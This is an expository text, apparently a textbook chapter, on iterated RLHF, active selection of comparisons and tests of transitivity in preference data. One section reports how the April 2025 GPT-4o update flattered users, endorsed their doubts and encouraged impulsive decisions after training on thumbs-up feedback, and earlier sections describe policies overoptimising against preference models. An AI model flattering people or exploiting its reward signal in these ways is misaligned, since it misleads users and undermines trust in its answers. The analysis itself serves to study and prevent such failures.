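The 2017 Atari experiments had discarded old answers on purpose. One possible reason for the difference is that the Atari policy continued from where it was, so it had little need for a reward that could rank a beginner's mistakes. A policy that restarts in every round goes back through its earlier behaviour. In the example with answer lengths, a simple preference model trained only on the second round would deduct 0.072 points per word at any length, so a restarted policy writing 50-word answers would learn to make them even shorter.

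#### Old preference models

A developer can also keep the preference models from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters to make a single model. With the smaller preference models, averaging the scores or the parameters did about as well as using the latest model alone. Combining scores requires running every model on every response, so the compute needed grows with each round.

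Averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked much better with the larger preference models. By the fourth round, these methods nearly matched training one model on all the data. Even the larger models had only 160 million parameters, so the experiment suggests a trend but doesn't show which option is best for a model thousands of times larger.

#### The old policy

Restarting each round from the original reference policy gave the most reliable results. Continuing from the previous round's policy keeps the earlier training, but it gave the worst results. Policies trained this way overoptimised in both of the first two rounds, and their average gold-model score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their responses had also become so uniform that there were few alternatives for PPO to reinforce. Policies restarted from the reference policy with the same kind of data improved in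 every round.

The researchers also tried a compromise, which places the new starting point between the last round's starting point and its result:

new start = (1 − η) × old start + η × old result

The calculation applies to each of the policy's parameters. With η at 0 the policy returns to its starting point, and with η at 1 it continues from where it finished. Values in between gave steady improvement on average, more so with larger preference models, but didn't fix the policies that had overoptimised most badly.

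These results may exaggerate the danger of continuing. Every policy trained for the full 6,000 steps, even if its quality had peaked long before, so continuing often meant starting from a policy that had already got worse. A developer who stopped each round before quality fell would have a better starting point, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart.

Several large projects have restarted anyway. Anthropic did so in its weekly rounds, and Llama 2's developers began each RLHF version from the base model. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes the same choice for an agent that operates a computer, although its reinforcement learning uses tasks that a program can check instead of human comparisons. The developers train each iteration's model from the same checkpoint and pass on improvements through better data, so that side effects of earlier training don't build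 up.

#### How many rounds help

In the simulation, the gap between the preference model's score and true quality narrowed from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round, whichever method the researchers used. Average scores also hid a mismatch between the full distributions of the preference model's and the gold model's scores, which grew again at high KL divergences in every round.

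The first round was probably weaker than a real one would be. Its preference model had only 1,000 comparisons, about half the minimum that Gao and colleagues had found useful, so some of the early improvement may come from simply having enough data. The gold model's preferences also stayed fixed and consistent, whereas real judges change, tire and sometimes become more demanding as responses improve. The plateau after three rounds applies to this set-up, and the 15 versions of Meta's chatbots show that a project with new prompts, users and features can keep improving for longer.

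### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

New feedback can also make the objective worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

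An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from users scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If users' feedback has 20% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The order reverses at one third, so two adjustments that are each harmless alone can reverse it together. OpenAI didn't publish its weights or say how much each change contributed, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment.

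A thumbs-up is also weaker evidence than a comparison, because the user judges one response to their own question without seeing a franker alternative. OpenAI found thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it acknowledges that these ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

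#### The checks that missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems.

OpenAI also tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This was a poor check on a model just trained to win users' approval, because flattering answers could do well in both the training and the test.

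The best warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

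#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when the user tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when training on feedback.

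Most of these changes concern the checks around the loop. More thumbs-up ratings from the same users would have given a more precise estimate of what pleased them at that moment, and the model was already too good at pleasing them. The testers had noticed the problem by using the model and judging whether it behaved as it should, which none of the user metrics measured.

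## Choosing which comparison to ask for next

If a policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, they form 120 pairs, but a project can rarely afford human judgements on more than a few, so it has to choose which pairs to show people in each round. Projects usually pick two responses at random, a practice that *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) calls passive exploration. *Active learning* instead uses the answers collected so far to choose the comparison whose answer would be most useful next.

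### What one answer can reveal

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is right and a person prefers A to B with probability p. The *Fisher information* in one judgement measures how much we learn from it about the score gap, and it equals the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap. The slope is 1 − p if A wins and −p if B wins, so its variance is p(1 − p). The more the slope depends on the answer, the more precisely the answers determine the gap.

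One judgement gives 0.25 units of information for a 50-50 pair and 0.0475 for a 95-5 pair, about a fifth as much. After n judgements of the same pair, the standard error of the gap is roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)). A hundred judgements therefore give a standard error of 0.20 for the 50-50 pair and 0.46 for the 95-5 pair. The 95-5 pair would need about 526 judgements to reach 0.20.

The gap for the 95-5 pair is hard to measure precisely, but it is easy to tell which response people prefer, because the true gap of 2.94 is more than six standard errors from zero after a hundred judgements. The best comparison to ask for next therefore depends on whether we want to know the size of a gap or only which response wins.

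The simplest selection rule, *uncertainty sampling*, selects the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%. Its weakness is that a preference model can predict 50% either because it has no evidence about which response people prefer or because it has plenty of evidence that they like both equally.

To separate these cases, we need several models that all fit the existing comparisons reasonably well. We also need a measure of uncertainty about a choice, its *entropy* in bits:

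H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at 50% and 0.47 bits at 90% or 10%. The expected information from an answer is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

Suppose two equally credible models predict whether a person will prefer A to B. The first gives A a 90% chance and the second gives it 10%. The average is 50%, so the person's answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If we knew which model was right, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the answer would remain. The answer therefore gives us, on average, 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. If the person picks A, the probability that the first model is right rises from 50% to 90%.

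If both models predict 50%, the calculation gives 1 − 1 = 0, because each answer is equally likely under both models and so can't favour one over the other. But the value is zero only if one of the models is right. If both have missed the same thing, the answers could still reveal it.

When the models differ only slightly, the expected information is approximately

p(1 − p) × v / (2 ln 2)

where v is the variance of the predicted score gap across the models. The formula combines both considerations. A useful question needs an outcome that is hard to predict and a gap that the models disagree about.

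### Rules for choosing a pair

#### Disagreement in an ensemble

In their 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues normally used three preference models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, used each model to predict the probability that a person would prefer the first clip in each pair, and kept the pairs with the highest variance in these predictions. Predictions of 20%, 50% and 80% have a variance of 0.06, while three predictions of 50% have a variance of zero, so this method skips pairs for which every model predicts 50%.

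#### Expected information gain

Another rule directly calculates how much information each pair's answer is expected to give and picks the pair with the most. It usually picks the same pair as the variance rule. But suppose two models predict 45% and 55% for one pair, and 89% and 99% for another. The variance is the same for both pairs, but the expected information is 0.007 bits for the first and 0.037 bits for the second, because an unexpected answer to the second would be strong evidence against the model that predicted 99%. Researchers often call either rule *infomax*.

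Both rules need a set of plausible models, and training many large networks takes a lot of compute. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, train only one network and use the curvature of its loss to estimate which nearby parameter values would fit the comparisons almost as well. If the loss rises steeply when a parameter changes, the data determine that parameter well. They compute the curvature only for the last layer, which has about 512 parameters, because the calculation would be too large for the whole network.

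#### Optimal experimental design

Statisticians have long studied how to plan measurements that give precise estimates of a model's parameters. In the earlier example, the score is a weighted sum of a response's length and its number of errors. Suppose people have made 16 comparisons between responses that differ by 100 words and four between responses that differ by one error, all with odds close to even. Each comparison adds about 0.25 to the information about the weight it tests, for a total of about 4 for the length weight and 1 for the error weight.

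*G-optimal design* reduces the largest variance among the predicted gaps, so it selects a comparison about errors next. *D-optimal design* maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which in this example is the product of the two numbers. Another comparison about length would raise the product from 4 to 4.25, and one about errors would raise it to 5, so D-optimal design also selects errors.

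With many features, let z be the vector of feature differences between two responses. The information matrix M is the sum of p(1 − p) z zᵀ over past comparisons. The variance of the predicted gap for a new pair is zᵀ M⁻¹ z, which is large when the new pair differs in ways that past pairs did not.

A similar quantity can also guide the policy's training. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the DPO objective that is larger for pairs of responses unlike those people have already compared. The bonus uses features from a language model's hidden states. The paper's guarantee assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of these features and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

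#### Duelling bandits

If the judges are users with their own questions, showing them a poor response is a loss to them. The *duelling bandit* problem takes this loss into account. A bandit is a slot machine, and the original bandit problem is to find the best of several machines without losing too much on the others. In the duelling version, each turn shows only which of two options won. The *regret* is the total loss from choosing options worse than the best.

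A popular method is *double Thompson sampling*. It draws a plausible preference model at random and picks the response that scores highest under that model. It then draws another model and picks a second response the same way. If the two responses are the same, it redraws the second model, and after a set number of failed attempts it picks the second response at random.

Suppose 60% of the plausible models rank response A first, 30% rank B first, 10% rank C first and none ranks D first. The method compares A with B about 71% of the time, A with C about 22% of the time, and B with C in nearly all the remaining cases. D hardly ever appears, even if its exact score is very uncertain. Infomax, by contrast, may use many comparisons to measure exactly how bad D is.

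Dwaracherla and colleagues tested these methods with simulated judges. A preference model picked the best of 100 responses from a fixed policy, Gemini Nano, and they counted how many comparisons the preference model needed to reach a given win rate. Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer comparisons than passive exploration, and fewer than infomax.

Cercola and colleagues combine the two aims. They pick the first response by Thompson sampling, then score each candidate for the second partly on its strength and partly on how uncertain the result of the comparison would be. Weighting the two equally worked best in 38 runs on a mathematical test function with two variables, a much simpler problem than writing text.

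Other methods use *optimism*, treating an uncertain option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how this can fail with comparisons, using an example with three options. Option A has a true score of 1, while B and C have scores of 0. An existing algorithm measures its uncertainty relative to A, so if it hasn't tried A yet, it gives B and C a large bonus. The policy then produces B and C, and comparing them with each other doesn't show how either compares with A.

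Li and Yan prove that the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying far from optimal for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the range of possible scores to the KL penalty weight. If that ratio is 10, the policy can stay far from optimal for about 11,000 rounds.

Comparing new responses with those of a fixed reference policy doesn't solve the problem, because if the reference responses are poor, the new ones almost always win and p(1 − p) is close to zero. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the responses used for comparison improve too. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay, but only for a limited set of options without prompts. Their bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options, and a language model can write an astronomical number of responses.

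### DeepMind's test with 200,000 prompts

Earlier studies reported that active learning for language models cut the number of comparisons needed by a factor of two to five. In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a factor of more than ten in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had learned from example answers but not from preferences. They trained it using 200,000 prompts about subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, and kept another 1,000 for the final evaluation.

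In the experiment, a preference model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices replaced human judges. For each pair of responses, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference between the model's scores into a probability, then drew the choice at random with that probability. They compared four ways of collecting and using these choices, with prompts in batches of 64.

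| Variant | Responses compared | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random responses from the starting policy | Once, after all the choices have been collected |
| Periodic | Two random responses from the latest policy | Every 25,600 choices, with both models retrained from their starting points on all the data |
| Online | A random two of 16 responses from the current policy | After every 64 choices, with small adjustments to both models |
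| Information-directed | The pair among the 16 with the most disputed outcome | As in the online variant |

#### How the most disputed pair is found

The preference model in the information-directed variant consists of the Gemma network without its output layer and an ensemble of 100 small additions that share this backbone. Each addition has two small networks, one fixed at its random starting values and one trained on the choices. Because the fixed networks differ, the ensemble members make different predictions about unfamiliar responses until the trained networks learn to compensate. The ensemble increases the number of parameters by less than 5%.

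For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and each of the ensemble's 100 members predicts the outcome for all 120 pairs. The judge then compares the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across members. The main preference model, the ensemble and the policy then learn from the batch.

For one prompt, the task was to say whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least disputed pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most disputed pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", so the judge would be choosing between two different answers.

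#### Keeping the policy stable

Under continuous training, the policy improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse. The training signal for each response was its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal. For example, if a response has a 60% chance of winning, the two signals are normally +0.10 and −0.10, and a constant of 0.01 would change them to +0.11 and −0.09. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

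Training the policy directly on the choices without a preference model, as DPO does, worked somewhat better than the offline variant but much worse than the online one.

#### What the experiment measured

The information-directed variant reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 choices as the offline variant did with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated judge prefers the trained policy's response to the starting policy's.

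The widely quoted thousandfold gain is a projection. The researchers fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each variant, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. The curves predict that the information-directed variant would need a million choices to match the offline variant with a billion. That extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of choices the researchers collected. The formula also assumes that both win rates would eventually approach 100%. A small error in either exponent could change the projected gain enormously.

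Even the measured tenfold gain can't all be due to better questions, because the offline variant also lacked continuous updates and the stabilising constant. The fair test of question selection compares the information-directed variant with the online variant, since both have those features. The information-directed variant did better there too, but the paper doesn't report how many choices question selection alone saved.

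The simulated judge also made the task easier than it would be with people. It was designed to choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which every preference model in the experiment also used. With real people, the ensemble might keep disagreeing about a pair because the question is ambiguous or different judges want different things, and the rule could use many of its questions on such pairs. The experiment also used the simulated judge to measure the final win rates, so it couldn't reveal whether a policy had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

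### When random pairs do as well or better

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that their disagreement rule performed worse than random selection on some tasks. Simulated judges gave the answers, so human error wasn't the cause. The researchers called the rule a crude approximation and wrote that a better one would consider how much each answer would help improve the policy. The variance in the models' predictions was also a rough estimate, because the ensemble had only three models.

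*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for active selection when training policies with DPO on fresh responses. The study used four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and AI judges ranging from a small, weak preference model to GPT-5. Active selection took about 20 times as long per cycle as random selection. It helped most with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. In tests of harmlessness with two of the judges, the Gemma model's average benchmark accuracy fell by 10 and 12 points with random pairs but hardly changed with active selection.

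This result is weak evidence about the DeepMind rule, because Oh and colleagues tested a very different one. Their rule first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap between the scores implied by the policy. A large predicted gap usually means the winner is already fairly clear, so comparing these pairs should give little information about the scores.

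Yet large gaps helped in another experiment. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 language models and compared rules for choosing one pair per prompt. An AI judge gave each response separate marks, and the response with the higher average won. The researchers used the resulting pairs to train a policy with DPO and to train a new preference model.

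Besides infomax and double Thompson sampling, they tested MaxMinLCB, which picks the response with the best worst-case chance of beating any rival and pairs it with the rival against which that chance is lowest. They also designed two new rules. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws two plausible models and pairs the response the first ranks highest with the response the second ranks lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible chance that one response beats the other.

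The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The policy was tested on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat, and the preference model on RewardBench 2.

| How the pair was chosen | Policy trained with DPO | Preference model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 1.6 | 23.0 |
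| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

All three established rules gave worse policies than random selection. Infomax gave a slightly better preference model, but the researchers treat differences below 2 points on that test as noise. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either of the new rules gave a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs.

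Melikidze and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses but paired them with others that were nearly as good. A pair with one strong and one weak response gives DPO a clear direction, so it can be a good training example even when the better response is obvious and comparing the two does little to measure the scores.

This may explain why double Thompson sampling did well in 2024 and badly here. In the earlier experiment, comparisons only had to improve a preference model's choice among finished responses, so focusing on the best candidates made sense. How much large gaps help may also depend on the pool. Thirty models of very different sizes produce many strong and weak responses to the same prompt, while 16 responses from one policy are likely to be more alike. The training method matters too. When the researchers replaced DPO with IPO or a related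 method called SimPO, random pairs did remarkably well, but only with large datasets.

Better selection is also worth less when judgements are cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 answers for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for a training run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns. A project that pays doctors or lawyers for each comparison has more reason to use computing time to choose the questions.

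### How many answers are necessary

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, ask how many labels a learner needs to predict, with a chosen level of confidence, the more popular response in every pair of a fixed collection. Close pairs need far more labels than others. Labelling one pair repeatedly until its estimated gap is two standard errors from zero takes about 20 labels if the true gap is 1 and about 1,600 if it is 0.1.

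Ordinary G-optimal and D-optimal designs are meant to make all the estimates precise. Zhao and Jun point out that this wastes labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. They propose asking about the pair whose confidence interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. This amount is the margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap. The table gives three invented examples.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty |
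|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A rule based only on the margin of error would select pair 1, although its interval, from 0.5 to 3.5, already identifies the winner. Uncertainty sampling would select pair 3, which has the smallest estimated gap. Zhao and Jun's rule selects pair 2, where the winner is unclear and the estimate is still imprecise.

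They prove how much this can save in a simple case with d unrelated pairs. One pair has a small gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. A G-optimal rule spreads its questions almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as d/ε². The new rule stops asking about the easy pairs once they are settled, so its total grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

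#### A limit for every rule

Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of answers any reliable method needs. They consider alternative scores that would reverse the winner of at least one pair but predict nearly the same answers as the true scores. A learner must collect enough answers to rule out every such alternative. This takes more answers when the alternatives are closer to the true scores, however the learner chooses its questions.

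A second, more complicated algorithm comes close to this bound. It spreads its questions so as to minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

variance of the estimated gap / (true gap)²

The true gaps are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them in stages and drops each pair from its list of targets once the winner is clear. The main term in the number of labels it needs matches the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the largest gap. Earlier guarantees for active preference learning covered only the worst case, so they did not reflect how much easier some collections of pairs are than others.

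Standard confidence intervals assume that the choice of questions doesn't depend on earlier answers, but an active learner uses those answers to choose its next question. For the proof to hold, the algorithm has to ask all its selected questions again at the end, which doubles the number of answers it needs, and fit the final model only to the new answers. Developers who use active selection also need some randomly chosen pairs for testing, because accuracy on the most disputed pairs is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones.

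#### Tests on recorded human choices

Zhao and Jun tested their simpler rule on the human choices in HH-RLHF, which may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. They trained only a final scoring layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, requested labels in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule gave more accurate preference models than random selection and four other active methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

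They also had the trained models pick the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger preference models judged the picks. Their rule did better on average in every comparison, but some confidence intervals included zero. The gain in accuracy on recorded pairs is therefore clearer than the gain in the quality of the chosen responses.

These two goals can require different questions. In the example with 100 pairs, about half the labels go to the single pair with a gap of 0.1, where people prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time. Getting that pair wrong would hardly affect users' opinion of the policy. Zhao and Jun leave open how a preference model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it. Their bounds give the number of labels needed to predict the winners, and a good policy may require more or fewer.

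## Testing whether one score can describe the choices

Most ways of learning from comparisons assume that a single score per response can describe people's choices. Suppose people compare three responses, A, B and C, 10 times per pair. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 7 times and C beats A 7 times. Each response wins 10 of its 20 comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate in every pair. More comparisons with results in the same proportions would not change that prediction.

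### Weak and strong transitivity

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Since people don't always repeat their choices, statisticians define transitivity in terms of probabilities. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) gives three versions, which all apply when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C at least half the time. *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the lower of the other two win rates, and *strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least as high as the higher one.

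If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 50% of the time under weak stochastic transitivity, 70% under the moderate version and 80% under the strong one. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because it fixes the rate at a single value, about 90.3%.

Choices can fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, and B beats C about 88% of the time. A should rank first because it beats both rivals. But at these rates, if people compare each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons, B wins 128 and C wins 52. When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted model ranks options by total wins, so it puts B first. This could happen if C has a fault that is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A. More comparisons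 of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

### Separating cycles from noise

Noise alone produces many cycles. If three responses are equally good and people judge each pair once, each result is like a coin flip. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so about a quarter of such triples will form a cycle. Even the three summaries with fitted scores of 2.22, 1.38 and 0 would produce a cycle 11% of the time.

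A raw cycle rate is therefore hard to interpret. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had AI judges compare long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model. Random errors on close pairs could produce rates like these.

The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is exactly as likely as its reverse, because the odds around the loop multiply to 1. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A 70% of the time each, the first cycle has a probability of 34% and the reverse only 3%. Equivalently, the model requires the log odds to sum to zero around every loop, but in this example they sum to 3 × ln(7/3), or 2.54.

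Two tests of the cycle from the start of this section give different results. The first compares log-likelihoods, which are −20.79 with equal scores and −18.33 if each pair has its own win rate of 70%. Twice the difference is 4.94. If the Bradley-Terry model were right, noise would produce a value at least this large only about 2.6% of the time, so this is fair evidence against the model. The second test is for a violation of weak transitivity, which requires all three majorities to be real. When two responses are evenly matched, a given one still wins at least 7 of 10 comparisons about 17% of the time, so any of the three majorities could easily be due to chance. With 100 judgements per pair and the same win rates, there would be little doubt that the cycle was real.

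Most tests assume that choices are transitive and look for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that finding no such evidence doesn't show that choices are transitive, since there may simply be too few comparisons. Toyoda's test instead assumes that weak transitivity fails and asks whether the data rule this out. If people judged a pair n times and one option won a share x of the judgements, the cost of supposing that the two are really level is

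2n [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))]

In the summaries example, A beat B in 7 of 10 comparisons, B beat C in 8 and A beat C in 9. The true preferences can be cyclic only if the majority between A and C is wrong, which gives a test statistic of 7.4, or if both other majorities are wrong, which gives 1.6 + 3.9 = 5.5. The test uses the smaller value. Since 5.5 is above the 5% threshold of 4.23, the data support weak transitivity. However, that threshold is exact only for large samples, and Toyoda's simulations used at least 100 judgements per pair.

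With more than three options, the test uses the lowest cost among all triples, and Toyoda proves that the threshold stays the same. A single triple of nearly equal options is therefore enough to make the test inconclusive.

These tests need repeated judgements of the same pairs, which chatbot datasets rarely contain, so the available evidence comes from choices between gambles, from votes on whole language models and from AI judges.

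### Choices between gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles to provoke cycles. The first paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the probability of winning by 1/24, so the last paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Someone comparing neighbouring gambles may ignore the small difference in probability and take the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles the difference in probability is obvious, so the same person may prefer the last, which completes a cycle. Tversky tested eight people, chosen because they had shown signs of this pattern, and concluded that some of them violated weak transitivity.

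Critics objected that a person's ranking may change from one occasion to another. Suppose someone ranks three gambles ABC on a third of days, BCA on another third and CAB on the rest. Each day's choices are consistent, but overall the person makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time: A over B, B over C and C over A. In 2016, *Risky decision making* noted that such a mixture of rankings could have produced Tversky's data. Pooling choices from people who are each consistent but rank the gambles differently can have the same effect.

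A ranking that changes from day to day can explain only moderate cycles. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so at most two of the three can hold on any day, and the three win rates can add up to at most 200%. Those in our opening example add up to 210%, but ten judgements per pair are too few to rule out a true total of 200% or less.

In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was still lacking. Ranyard and Taylor report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky but later ones cast doubt on the evidence. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) combined Tversky's eight participants with 18 from a later replication, and 9 of the 26 reached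 the highest level of consistency on its measure.

Even gambles designed to produce cyclic preferences have produced few clear cycles. But chatbot responses differ in more ways than gambles do, and a judge could focus on accuracy in one pair and tone in the next.

### Votes on language models

Xing looked for cycles in human votes from Chatbot Arena. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a cyclic remainder, which made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares. In votes simulated from the Bradley-Terry model, noise produced a cyclic share of 2.5% on average, and the share reached 4.2% in less than 1% of simulations.

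The cyclic part is therefore probably real but small. After a correction for noise, using scores instead of a separate probability for each pair loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, compared with the 1 bit in a vote between evenly matched models. The cycles may also come from combining votes on different prompts. If one model is better at coding and another at conversation, the combined votes can form a cycle even when scores describe the responses to each prompt perfectly.

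Individual cycles are easy to find in such data. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that Arena results for three early chatbots, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy, violate weak transitivity. One model in the dataset still beat every other, so the cycle didn't affect first place.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found a more systematic misfit in 1.8 million Arena votes. When two models were versions of the same model, the votes were more one-sided than the models' scores implied. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted, which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. For models of different sizes from the same generation, the factor was 1.26. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%.

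This is the same effect as in the example of the summary with a typo. Two similar models differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more reliably. The smaller 2025 dataset showed the same pattern, though less conclusively. The result is also evidence against limited attention as the main explanation for the misfit, since judges who overlook small differences should make votes between similar models less one-sided. A developer comparing a new version of a model with the old one should trust direct comparisons between the two more than the gap between their overall scores.

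AI judges can depart further from a single score. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They measured how far each model's choices fell short of strong transitivity and compared the result with simulations based on a single noisy ranking. In nearly all cases, noise could not explain the violations, even when the wording and order of the options were fixed. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

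Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings, much as Tversky's critics suggested people do. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one. But one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 3 12B's choices on three of the four tasks, so a developer who uses an AI judge in place of people should test that judge.

### What the fit recovers when no score is right

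Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded comparisons instead of assuming that true scores exist. For a given prompt, let P(y, z) be the share of records in which y is the chosen response and z the rejected one. They prove that a Bradley-Terry score exists exactly when some positive function h satisfies

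P(y, z) / P(z, y) = h(y) / h(z)

for every pair that people compare. The score is then the logarithm of h.

One score can describe the choices if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, for example from a good and a bad generator. A response's score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its share among chosen responses to its share among rejected ones. If it makes up 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones, its score is ln 3, or 1.10. Independence fails when someone creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one, as Llama 3's annotators sometimes did. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may then be wrong. However, the model can hold without independence, so a violation is only a warning sign.

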